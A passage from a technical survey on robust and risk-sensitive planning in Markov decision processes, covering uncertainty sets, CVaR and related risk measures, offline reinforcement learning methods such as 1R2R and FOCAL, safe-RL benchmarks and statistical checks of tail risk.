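In a robust MDP, the planner maximises the mean return under the worst model in the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}E_P[X^\pi].$$

If the chance of a loss in the lottery could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the worst-case mean of A is $10-0.07\times110=2.3$, so B is better by this measure.

The idea goes back to at least 1973. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the theory that most later work uses. Its central equation is a robust version of value iteration:

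$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal U(s,a)$ is the set of plausible distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. For each action, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution with the lowest average value, and the agent takes the action for which this lowest average is highest. Repeated sweeps converge as in ordinary value iteration.

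The inner minimum is often easy to compute. Suppose the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The planner sorts the next states by reward plus value and moves a probability of $\varepsilon/2$ from the best ones to the worst. For example, if three next states are worth 10, 4 and −20 and have estimated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the mean is 2.2. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the planner moves 10 percentage points from the first state to the last, and the mean falls to −0.8.

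This recursion has the same form as the one for a coherent nested risk measure. If $\mathcal U(s,a)$ contains all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the estimate, the planner in effect applies EVaR at level $\alpha$ at every step. In a robust MDP, however, the planner should choose the size of the set based on how wrong the estimates could be, rather than on an attitude to risk as in a nested risk measure.

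### Why the adversary needs separate choices

The robust recursion assumes that the adversary can choose the distribution for each state-action pair independently. Uncertainty sets with this property are called sa-rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal.

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another. The agent may then do better by randomising. Suppose two routes have chances of blockage that add up to 10%, but nobody knows the split. An agent that always takes the same route faces a worst-case chance of 10%. If it tosses a coin to choose, the chance is 5% whatever the split. An sa-rectangular set would have to allow a 10% chance on both routes at the same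 time, so the coin toss would gain nothing.

Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice of distribution in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, where its actions are the distributions it can choose in each state and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Value iteration can then find the worst model for that policy.

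Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether $n$ points connected by one-way links have a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Each point becomes a state, and the agent makes no decisions and receives a reward of 1 each time it is at the starting point. The adversary chooses the probability of following each link, but the probabilities of the links into each point must also sum to 1, so its choices at different states depend on each other.

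Under this condition, the average time to get back to the start can't exceed $n$ steps. The agent's return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can reduce it to this value only if every trip back to the start takes exactly $n$ steps. This requires the round trip to exist, so a fast method for computing the worst-case return would also solve the classic problem.

The best policy may also need memory if the set has gaps. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does. The set contains just two models, which differ in which action leads to the reward. A policy without memory can't guarantee a higher return than tossing a coin for every choice. An agent with memory can toss a coin for the first choice, see which action leads to the reward, and take that action from then on. With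 $\gamma=0.9$, this raises the guaranteed return from 2.4 to 4.3.

A planner can restore the simple, memoryless policy by adding all models between these two to the set. But the adversary can then make each action yield a reward half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and the guarantee drops back to 2.4.

Grand-Clément also shows that the uncertainty set essentially has to be rectangular for the robust recursion to give the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors.

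### Building the set from data

Planners usually centre the set on the estimated probabilities and include every distribution within a chosen distance. If the true model is in the set, every policy's true mean return is at least its computed worst-case value. So if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, this bound holds with at least 95% probability for all policies at once, including the one the planner picks because it looks best. The worst-case value therefore avoids the optimism described above.

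The table shows what happens to option A if 5% of the recorded plays were losses. The upper limit is a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

| Recorded plays | Upper limit on the chance of a loss | Worst-case mean of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2% | −1.3 | B |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 3.1 | A |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 4.1 | A |

A larger set protects against larger errors but lowers the return that the planner can guarantee. With 100 records, the planner guards against a 10% chance of a loss, and so gives up an average of 1.5 per play if the true chance is 5%.

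The choice of distance measure also affects which outcomes the planner considers. If the set is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate, every distribution in it gives zero probability to next states that never appear in the records. For example, if 20 plays of A happened to include no loss, every distribution in the set would give a loss zero probability. A set based on the total absolute change in probabilities can include distributions that allow a loss, provided that the modeller has listed it as a possible outcome.

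For models with many states, general-purpose confidence sets can be very wide. Suppose an MDP has 10 states and 3 actions, with 1,000 records for each of the 30 state–action pairs. To be 95% sure that all 30 sets contain the true distributions, a standard inequality by Weissman and colleagues requires $\varepsilon=0.16$. The adversary can add 8 percentage points to the probability of the worst next state at every step. If that state is a crash with an estimated probability of 0.1%, the planner uses 8.1% instead.

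### Too much caution

The main objection to robust MDPs is that they can be far too cautious. As Rigter puts it, a planner may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely worst case.

Rectangularity makes this worse because it allows every error to reduce the agent's return at once. Suppose the planner estimates a policy's return by adding 30 estimated amounts, each with a standard error of 1 and with independent errors. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the planner can be 95% sure that the estimated return is at most 9 too high. A rectangular set that covers all 30 amounts with 95% confidence has to allow an error of 2.93 in each. In its worst case, all 30 amounts are overestimated by that much, and the return is 88 below the estimate.

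Some researchers have therefore looked for sets that link the errors but still allow efficient planning. In 2012 Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed limiting how many times the system can deviate from the estimated model, an approach they called "lightning does not strike twice". The planner includes the number of deviations so far in the state. With at most 3 deviations, the worst case in the example is 8.8 below the estimate instead of 88. However, the planner has to justify the limit of 3, and a shared cause such as a wet year can easily produce errors in all 30 amounts.

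Goyal and Grand-Clément instead describe every transition distribution as a mixture of a few shared factors. The adversary chooses each factor separately, so an error in one factor affects many states in a consistent way.

Another response is to change the objective. A policy's regret in a given model is the best mean return possible in that model minus the policy's own mean return. A minimax-regret planner chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set of models is smallest. If the chance of loss is between 3% and 7%, option A's regret is largest at 7%, where A earns 0.7 less than B, and option B's is largest at 3%, where B earns 3.7 less than A. The minimax-regret planner therefore chooses A, although the robust planner chooses B.

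Regret accounts for missed opportunities, but its rankings can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose there is also an option C, which earns 8 on average if the chance of a loss is 7% but loses 50 on average if it is 3%. C's largest regret is much higher than A's or B's. But adding C raises A's largest regret to 5.7 and B's only to 5, so B now ranks above A.

Minimax regret is also hard to compute, because the best possible return differs from model to model. Rigter proposed an approximation for MDPs and at first claimed that it was exact under certain assumptions, but later corrected that claim. The method can plan over several steps at a time to account for links between errors. This improves the solution but requires more computation.

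### Beliefs about the model

Uncertainty sets do not record which of their models are more plausible. A planner who can assign probabilities to the models has more choices. Suppose the chance of a loss is 3% with probability 0.3, 5% with probability 0.6 and 7% with probability 0.1. The mean return of A in these three models is 6.7, 4.5 and 2.3 respectively, while B always earns 3.

| Objective | Option A | Option B | Better option |
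|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the models | 4.94 | 3 | A |
| 10% VaR over the models | 4.5 | 3 | A |
| 10% CVaR over the models | 2.3 | 3 | B |
| Worst model | 2.3 | 3 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.7 | 3.7 | A |

The VaR in the second row is the percentile objective that Delage and Mannor studied in 2010. It maximises the level that the mean return reaches with a given confidence, here 90%. A robust planner with a 90% uncertainty set also guarantees such a level, but usually a lower one, because the set has to cover errors that don't matter for the chosen policy. The percentile objective avoids this excess caution. Like any VaR, it doesn't account for how low the mean return is in the remaining 10% of models.

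Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Ambiguity*, apply the ERM to the belief instead. If $R_m(\pi)$ is the mean return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, and $\mu(m)$ is the probability of that model, the objective is

$$-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_m\mu(m)\,e^{-\beta R_m(\pi)}.$$

The planner can choose any degree of caution between the average over the models and the worst model by varying $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, option A has a value of 4.07 and is still better than B. The ERM of A's return, which also includes the effect of luck, was already −70 at $\beta=0.1$.

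They prove that, under continuity and compactness conditions, the best policy is also optimal for a planner that averages over models but starts from a more pessimistic belief. In the example, the pessimistic belief raises the probability of the 7% model from 10% to 59%. The result also holds for CVaR over the models. This equivalence makes the objective easier to explain to a user, but the planner still has to find the right belief. It also has to plan for an agent that learns about the model as it acts, so the policy generally depends on the history.

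### Which of these objectives stay tractable

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) asked which risk measures over models allow a backward recursion on the original states. They considered measures that depend only on the distribution of the mean return and never prefer a return that is lower in every case, and they assumed that errors in different states are independent. If the true model is unknown but stays the same throughout the run, only the worst case and the best case allow this recursion in every such MDP. The average also allows it, but only if a new model is drawn at every step.

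One of their examples, adapted here to a machine, shows why using average probabilities fails when the true model is fixed. A machine earns 1 in its first year and 1 in every later year that it survives, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Its yearly chance of survival is fixed but unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The true average return is 1.39. A backward recursion that uses the average survival chance of 50% every year gives only 1.33, because it ignores that a machine that has already lasted five years is probably durable.

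The general proof shows that any measure that allows the recursion must double the value when every return doubles, which rules out the ERM. The measure must also make the value of a sum of independent returns equal the sum of their values, which rules out CVaR. Further conditions eliminate mixtures of the worst case, the average and the best case.

Benyamine and colleagues also summarise how hard the main objectives are to optimise. The entries for the worst model assume a rectangular, convex set.

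| Objective over the models | Same model throughout | New model at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Average | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| VaR (percentile) | NP-hard | NP-hard |

They say it is unknown how hard the corresponding problems are for CVaR and the ERM. Their result explains why robust MDPs remain the standard choice despite complaints that they are too cautious. It doesn't rule out other methods, such as adding the belief to the state or improving a policy by gradient steps, but these are less simple than value iteration.

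### Bad luck under a correct model

All the objectives above take the mean return within each model, so they protect against model error but not against bad luck. Suppose the operator can bet on a coin known to be fair, winning 10,010 on heads and losing 10,000 on tails. The uncertainty set contains a single model, in which the bet has a mean return of 5. A robust planner therefore chooses the bet over a guaranteed 3, even though the bet loses 10,000 half the time.

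Robust planning can be badly wrong for a single run, and it becomes less cautious with more data. With 100 records the robust planner avoids option A, but with 10,000 it chooses A, which loses 100 in one run out of 20, because the worst-case mean is now high enough. Static CVaR is also a worst-case mean over a set of models, as shown earlier, but the size of that set depends on $\alpha$ and doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

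A planner can guard against both a wrong model and bad luck by computing a risk measure under the worst plausible model. If the chance of a loss may be as high as 7%, the worst-case 10% CVaR of A is −67, compared with −45 when the chance is exactly 5%. This is doubly cautious because the planner assumes the worst model and then considers only the worst 10% of runs.

Rigter's alternative uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the agent's current belief about the model. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each transition, so the plan can include finding out which model is true and then using that knowledge. Rigter maximises the CVaR of the return in this MDP, which treats low returns the same whether they occur because the true model is unfavourable or because the agent is unlucky. For a single play of option A under the belief above, the overall chance of a loss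 is 4.6%, and the 10% CVaR is −40.6.

Rigter plans in this larger MDP with Monte Carlo tree search. Bayesian optimisation helps to choose the adversary's moves in this search, using the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

The approach has several limits. It needs a prior belief, and if the prior gives a model zero probability, no observation can raise it. Rigter developed it for small problems with discrete states and actions. It also relies on the recursion over risk levels that Hau and colleagues showed to be flawed, so it may not find the policy with the best CVaR.

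The agent learns slowly when the danger is rare. After one loss, the probability that the 7% model is correct rises only from 10% to 15%. The agent would need about 1,500 plays to distinguish a 7% chance of loss from a 5% chance with a 5% error rate either way, and it would lose 100 in roughly 75 to 105 of those plays.

The CVaR of a single run can also understate the risk to an operator with many machines. For one play of option A, only the overall 4.6% chance of a loss matters, and the CVaR would be the same if the planner knew that chance exactly. Over 10,000 plays, however, the average return is close to 6.7, 4.5 or 2.3, depending on which model is true, and the operator has a 10% chance of doing worse across the whole fleet than with option B. To account for this, the planner has to apply the risk measure to the fleet's total return.

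## Learning a cautious policy from logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner starts with only a log, a fixed list of transitions that each record a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The log comes from a behaviour policy, which may be a doctor's habits, an old controller or a mixture of several sources. The learner can't try an action to find out what it does, whereas a planner with a set of plausible models can simulate each of them.

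### Errors where the log has no data

Suppose a delivery robot's log contains only speeds from 1 to 3 m/s. A planner fits five neural networks to the log, each starting from different random weights, and uses each network to predict the return from driving at 2 m/s and at 6 m/s.

| Speed | Five predictions | Mean | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 19, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 20 | 19.5 |
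| 6 m/s | −20, 10, 30, 45, 60 | 25 | −5 |

A speed of 6 m/s has the better mean, although the log contains no evidence about it. As before, picking the highest estimate tends to select overestimates, but here no data limit the error.

A robot that learns online would try 6 m/s, perhaps crash, and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. Because the value of a state depends on the best action in the next state, one inflated estimate also raises the value of every state that leads to it, and the policy steers towards the overestimated action. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the states and actions in the log and those that the learned policy reaches.

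The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the logged actions. Behaviour cloning imitates those actions, including the mistakes. TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) maximises the estimated return but adds a penalty for the squared distance from the recorded action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL, 2020) lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the log. All three methods are risk-neutral.

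### Short runs in several models

Model-based methods use the log to build a simulator. They typically repeat the last three of these steps many times:

- Fit an ensemble of models to the log.
- Pick a recorded state at random and simulate a few steps from it under the current policy.
- Penalise or worsen the outcomes where the models disagree.
- Update the policy and its value estimates on a mixture of simulated and recorded transitions.

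The simulated runs are short because model errors accumulate. If every step magnifies an error by 5%, the error grows by 28% over five steps but 131-fold over 100. The value estimate for the last simulated state replaces the steps that are not simulated.

Early methods differ mainly in the third step. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward. If the planner measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the five predictions and uses a multiple of 1, the value of driving at 6 m/s drops from 25 to −2.9, while the value at 2 m/s drops only to 19.4. MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) ends a simulated run with a large penalty as soon as the models disagree by more than a threshold.

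RAMBO, which Rigter presents as a way to solve a robust MDP, trains the model as an adversary to lower the policy's value while still fitting the log. The records keep the model's prediction near 20 at 2 m/s, but they don't prevent it from falling at 6 m/s.

A planner that penalises only disagreement between models is still risk-neutral about the system's own randomness. Like the robust planner, it would accept the 5% lottery once it had enough records.

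### One risk measure for luck and ignorance

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) addresses both problems at once. Its algorithm, 1R2R, pools the ensemble into one model and applies a nested risk measure to it. This penalizes actions whose outcomes vary widely, whether the variation comes from the system or from disagreement between models.

With CVaR at a one-step level of 70%, each simulated step works like this:

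- The current policy picks an action.
- The program draws ten candidate next states, each from a randomly chosen model.
- It ranks them by estimated value and discards the best three.
- It picks one of the other seven at random and adds the transition to the simulated data.

An ordinary learning algorithm trained on these transitions learns cautious values because the caution is already in the data. At a level of 50%, the program discards the five best candidates, and at 90% it discards only the best one.

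A Gaussian example shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Suppose every model predicts the next state with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the models' means vary with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and the value changes by $K$ per unit of state. Since the variances add,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = V-c_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $V$ is the value at the average prediction and $c_\alpha$ depends only on the level, with $c_\alpha=1.75$ at 10%. If $K=1$, $\sigma_A=3$ and $\sigma_E=4$, the reduction is 8.8. An action with $\sigma_A=5$ and no disagreement gets the same reduction.

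In a one-step test problem, an ordinary model-based learner chose an action of 1, outside the range of the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 had the best mean outcome, but its outcomes varied widely. The action with the best 10% CVaR was −0.35, which was well represented in the data and had less variable outcomes.

Treating the two sources alike keeps the algorithm simple, but it prevents the user from being more cautious about one than the other. Rigter and colleagues suggest that adjusting the caution for each source separately could matter if the ensemble estimates one of them badly. Pooling also treats the model as changing at every step, whereas the real system follows the same unknown model throughout.

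### Results and ablations for 1R2R

The tests covered four kinds of problem. Twelve standard logs came from simulated robots without randomness, and there the goal was a high mean. In the other three, the goal was the static 10% CVaR:

- In currency exchange, the agent must convert 100 units before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. The log came from a random policy.
- In HIV treatment, the agent sets doses of two drugs for 50 periods of 20 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. The log came from a partly trained learner.
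- Two walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D, had to cope with random gusts. There were twelve logs, with two strengths of gust.

On the robots without randomness, 1R2R was competitive with the strongest risk-neutral methods. Without the risk measure, training diverged on several logs, and on one Hopper log the average score fell from about 93 to 55. Caution therefore helped even when only the average score mattered, because it kept the policy near the data.

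The next table shows currency exchange and HIV treatment, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert averages 100.

| Method | Currency, mean | Currency, worst 10% | HIV, mean | HIV, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| 1R2R without risk measure | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
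| TD3+BC | 100.4 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| O-RAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

In currency exchange, using the risk measure doubled the tail average and lowered the mean by about a fifth. A single model did almost as well as five, probably because the random policy that collected the data had covered the problem broadly. On the HIV problem, risk-neutral RAMBO matched 1R2R, so pessimism about the model was enough, and aversion to the system's randomness added little.

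The results with gusts are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, 1R2R is the best method for the tail on "medium" logs, which come from a half-competent policy, and "replay" logs, which come from that policy's whole training history. The table gives the average tail score over the four logs of each kind, including "expert" logs, which mix half-competent and expert behaviour.

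| Method | Medium | Replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
| O-RAAC | 13.2 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| RAMBO | 25.5 | 36.2 | 25.6 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 |

1R2R led on replay logs. On each of the four medium logs, however, another method had a better tail average, and over all twelve logs the risk-neutral CQL averaged 42.4 against 1R2R's 36.9. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods do less well on mixed logs. Their models also predict a single Gaussian, which can't represent two distinct outcomes, such as a robot recovering or falling.

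Using more computation, by enlarging the ensemble from 7 networks to 20 or drawing 50 candidates instead of 10, gave similar or slightly worse scores. Recorded transitions were essential. Training on simulated transitions alone cut the tail score on one Walker2D log from 46.0 to 1.8.

The tuning is a bigger concern, because Rigter and colleagues tried six combinations of run length and one-step risk level for each log, tested the resulting policies in the true environment, and kept the best combination. They tuned most of the competing methods in the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour 1R2R. But a hospital can't try six policies on patients to choose a setting, so its results would probably be worse than those in the tables. To choose a setting, the hospital would have to estimate each policy's returns from the log alone.

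The one-step level is also hard to choose by reasoning. The best value for HIV treatment was 70%, which nobody could have derived from the goal of protecting the worst-off tenth of patients. Although 70% sounds mild, the factors of 1/0.7 can compound to about 56 million over 50 steps.

### Pessimistic return distributions

O-RAAC and CODAC, both from 2021, use distributional reinforcement learning to estimate quantiles of the future return for each state and action, without needing a model of the system. They differ in how they deal with distribution shift.

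Urpí, Curi and Krause built O-RAAC from two networks. One learns to imitate the recorded actions, and the other slightly adjusts the imitated action to raise the CVaR of the estimated return. A cap on the adjustment keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

CODAC, by Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, changes the estimates instead. During training, a penalty lowers the estimated quantiles for actions that the policy might choose but that are missing from the log, and raises them for recorded actions. Ma and colleagues proved that, in finite MDPs with a large enough penalty, the estimated quantiles converge with high probability to lower bounds on the true ones. The CVaR computed from them is then also a lower bound on the true CVaR.

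This protects against overestimating a policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy is the best for the whole run. Both methods choose each action by the CVaR of the future return, and Lim and Malik showed that this rule can produce a policy that optimises neither static nor nested CVaR.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) corrects this by adding the reward so far and the accumulated discount factor to the state. For CVaR, the method alternates between setting a threshold at the VaR of the current policy's estimated returns and training the policy to raise its average return, with each return capped at that threshold. One version, built on TD3+BC, also penalises distance from the recorded action.

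Each exact round improves the objective or leaves it unchanged, but the alternation can stop even when a better plan exists. In the two-step gamble at $\alpha=60\%$, always gambling has a VaR of 14. Always gambling is also the best plan for a threshold of 14, so the alternation stays at a CVaR of 2.33 and never reaches the plan with a CVaR of 3.33. The convergence proof covers finite problems with online learning, while only experiments support the offline version.

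They tested it on HIV treatment with an objective that gave 40% of the weight to the mean and 60% to the 10% CVaR.

| Method | Mean | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC with static risk | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| TD3+BC | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| CODAC | 49.1 | 10.9 |
| O-RAAC | 35.0 | 1.9 |

They didn't test 1R2R, but they built their log the same way as Rigter and colleagues, and TD3+BC scored nearly the same in both studies. 1R2R's earlier score of 53.9 therefore suggests that it still has better tail performance on this problem.

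Static risk gave mixed results on simulated robots with random penalties. Adding it to TD3+BC raised the average of the worst 20% of returns from 69.8 to 81.9 on Walker2D, but lowered it from 56.6 to 43.4 on Hopper and from 43.2 to 38.6 on HalfCheetah. Moghimi and Ku suspect that the drops came from noise in the lowest quantiles, which the learner estimates from the fewest samples. They also attribute part of their method's lead over O-RAAC and CODAC to the strength of TD3+BC itself.

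Theory has concentrated on simpler settings. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues analysed offline learning with the ERM when values are linear in known features. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the analysis to objectives of the form

$$\sup_z\bigl(z+E[u(X-z)]\bigr),$$

where $u$ is a concave utility function. This is the threshold formula for CVaR with a general $u$ in place of the shortfall, and other choices of $u$ give the mean and the ERM.

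### Judging safety without trying actions

A second line of work maximises the mean return under a cost limit. Many methods penalise expected cost, as in a constrained MDP, but they must estimate that cost from the log. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses on making this estimate accurate. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with different offline learners and tests them under small cost limits.

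Other methods judge each state separately. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every violation from there on. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, estimate this with a hazard score. They set $h(s)=-1$ in a state without cost and $h(s)=25$ in a state with cost, and train one network, $Q_h(s,a)$, to predict

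$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\bigl(h(s),\,V_h(s')\bigr)$$

for every recorded transition. A second network, $V_h(s)$, estimates a low expectile of $Q_h$ over the recorded actions in a state, which approximates the safest of them. The maximum carries a violation backwards to the states that lead to it. A state counts as feasible if $V_h(s)\le0$, and the learner never has to score an action that the log lacks.

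This judgement depends on which actions the log contains. If every driver on record braked too late at a certain corner, the corner looks infeasible even if earlier braking would have worked. Randomness causes the opposite error, because $Q_h$ averages over possible next states. With $\gamma$ close to 1, an action with a chance $p$ of a single violation scores about $25p-(1-p)$. This score is at most 0 when $p \le 1/26$, so an action with a 3.8% chance of a violation can be classified as safe.

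The FOCAL method then trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, with a correction that raises the estimated reward in feasible states and lowers the hazard score in infeasible ones. When the policy runs, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those with a positive hazard score, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest hazard score.

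Many earlier methods instead imitate each recorded action with a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. Overestimating the exponent by three multiplies the weight by about 20, so a few overestimated actions can dominate training. When Keswani and colleagues used such weights in FOCAL, its cost exceeded the limit at several points during training on both tasks they tried, while the original version's cost stayed below the limit.

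Learning a cautious policy this way requires examples of violations. A careful operator's log may contain none, in which case every recorded state looks safe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by combining the log with a description of the constraint.

### How often policies break the limit

In the 2026 comparison by Keswani and colleagues, only two of eight methods kept their average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. The tasks came from DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues assembled from three simulators and described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). DSRL contains more than 75,000 recorded runs across 38 tasks, in which robots move around hazards, run under speed limits or drive in traffic.

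The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return in the log, and a reward of 1 to the highest.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26 of 26 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 25 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 0.50 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | 14 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | 11 | 0.51 |
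| FISOR | 0 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 0 | 0.46 |

FISOR introduced the feasibility test that FOCAL uses, but it uses a slower process to generate actions. On one task, FISOR took about 18 seconds for 1,000 steps, compared with 1.4 seconds for FOCAL.

The zeros don't show that every training run stayed within the limit, because each cost is an average over three runs with 20 episodes each. An operator would deploy the policy from only one run. On one navigation task, FOCAL's average cost is 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have averaged about 1.9 times the limit. Similar arithmetic shows that at least one run exceeded the limit on at least four of the 26 tasks for FOCAL and at least two for FISOR.

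A policy whose average cost is within the limit can also exceed that limit in some episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) call a policy tail-safe only if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the limit, and they use this test to find policies that are safe only on average. With 20 episodes per trained policy, the worst 10% is two episodes, which is too few to estimate the tail cost reliably.

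These comparisons all come from researchers presenting a competing method, and some of their numbers aren't independent. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced LSPC, took most of its baseline scores from the DSRL paper. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) objects that one competing method's training relied on simulator access, which the benchmark doesn't normally allow.

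Other recent approaches still often fail. *DexDICE* (2026) imitates ten high-reward runs and ten safe runs and uses the rest of the log without reward or cost labels. It stayed within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of DSRL. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes its failures to logs in which high rewards come with high costs, because such logs contain too few examples of precise driving close to a hazard.

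### Artificial hazards and real data

Critics can object that nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots with hazards that researchers added afterwards. In Moghimi and Ku's HalfCheetah test, for instance, each step above a speed limit has a 10% chance of a penalty of 70. A robot that speeds for all 200 steps loses 1,400 on average, with a standard deviation of about 300. The test lacks the rare disasters that motivate tail objectives, so a cautious planner that uses the average loss in the worst 20% of runs, about 1,800, penalizes speeding only 30% more than one that uses the overall average.

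Such disasters may also be missing from the log. The models in an ensemble would then all predict safe outcomes, so 1R2R would have no disagreement to penalise. Disagreement is a sign that the log lacks an action, but the models can agree about a logged action and still miss its rare outcomes.

A benchmark with artificial randomness is still better than one with none, because it can reveal failures that the other would miss. IQL, a popular risk-neutral method, averaged 94.7 on a standard Hopper log without randomness. When Rigter and colleagues added moderate gusts and built a log in the same way, IQL averaged −0.5.

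DSRL's logs are also unusually informative. Liu and colleagues trained policies under many different cost limits and removed runs with similar rewards and costs, so the logs contain both safe and unsafe behaviour. A company's log more often reflects one way of working. The benchmark includes filters that imitate such narrower logs, for example by deleting the runs with high reward and low cost.

Evidence from real data is scarce. Moghimi and Ku used daily prices of a US share fund and a gold fund from 2005 to 2024, with cash as a third option. They trained on the first 80% of the period and tested on the rest, over episodes of 63 trading days. Compared with plain TD3+BC, putting 80% of the weight on the 20% CVaR lowered the average score from 100 to 85 but raised the tail score from 0.8 to 30.7 and reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value from 24% to 15%.

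The gain on unseen prices is encouraging, but the test period of about four years contains only 16 separate episodes, so the worst fifth is about three episodes. Putting all the weight on CVaR gave a tail score of 33.2, with a standard deviation of 40.6 across training runs, and the largest fall returned to 24%.

The trades in the log were also simulated. They came from a learner that Moghimi and Ku had first trained by trial and error on historical prices. They could train it this way because simulated trades don't affect prices, so anyone can compute what any portfolio would have earned on a recorded day. Offline learning is hard when this information is missing, as in medical records, which don't show how a patient would have responded to a treatment they didn't receive.

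## Checking a policy's tail risk before it is used

Planners and learning algorithms tend to overestimate the policies they choose, so an operator needs to check a policy separately before using it. In a small finite model, a model checker can compute the probability of failure exactly. In larger models, engineers usually simulate the policy many times and count the failures.

### Counting failures in simulation

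If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of no failure in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This is 5% when $pN$ is about 3, so an engineer who sees no failure in $N$ runs can be 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/N$. Supporting a claim that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure raises the bound to $4.7/N$ and the number of runs needed to about 47,000, and two failures raise them to $6.3/N$ and about 63,000.

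These bounds hold for a single policy and a number of runs that the engineer fixed beforehand. Suppose a team tests 20 policies that all fail slightly more often than the limit allows. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team that adjusts its policy and retests it after every failed test has the same problem.

### Confidence bounds for CVaR

Counting failures ignores how bad they are. To estimate CVaR, the engineer averages the worst share $\alpha$ of the simulated returns, but this estimate can be too high by chance. A simple confidence bound starts from the whole distribution. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true probability of a return at or below any given level exceeds the simulated frequency by at most

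$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2N}}.$$

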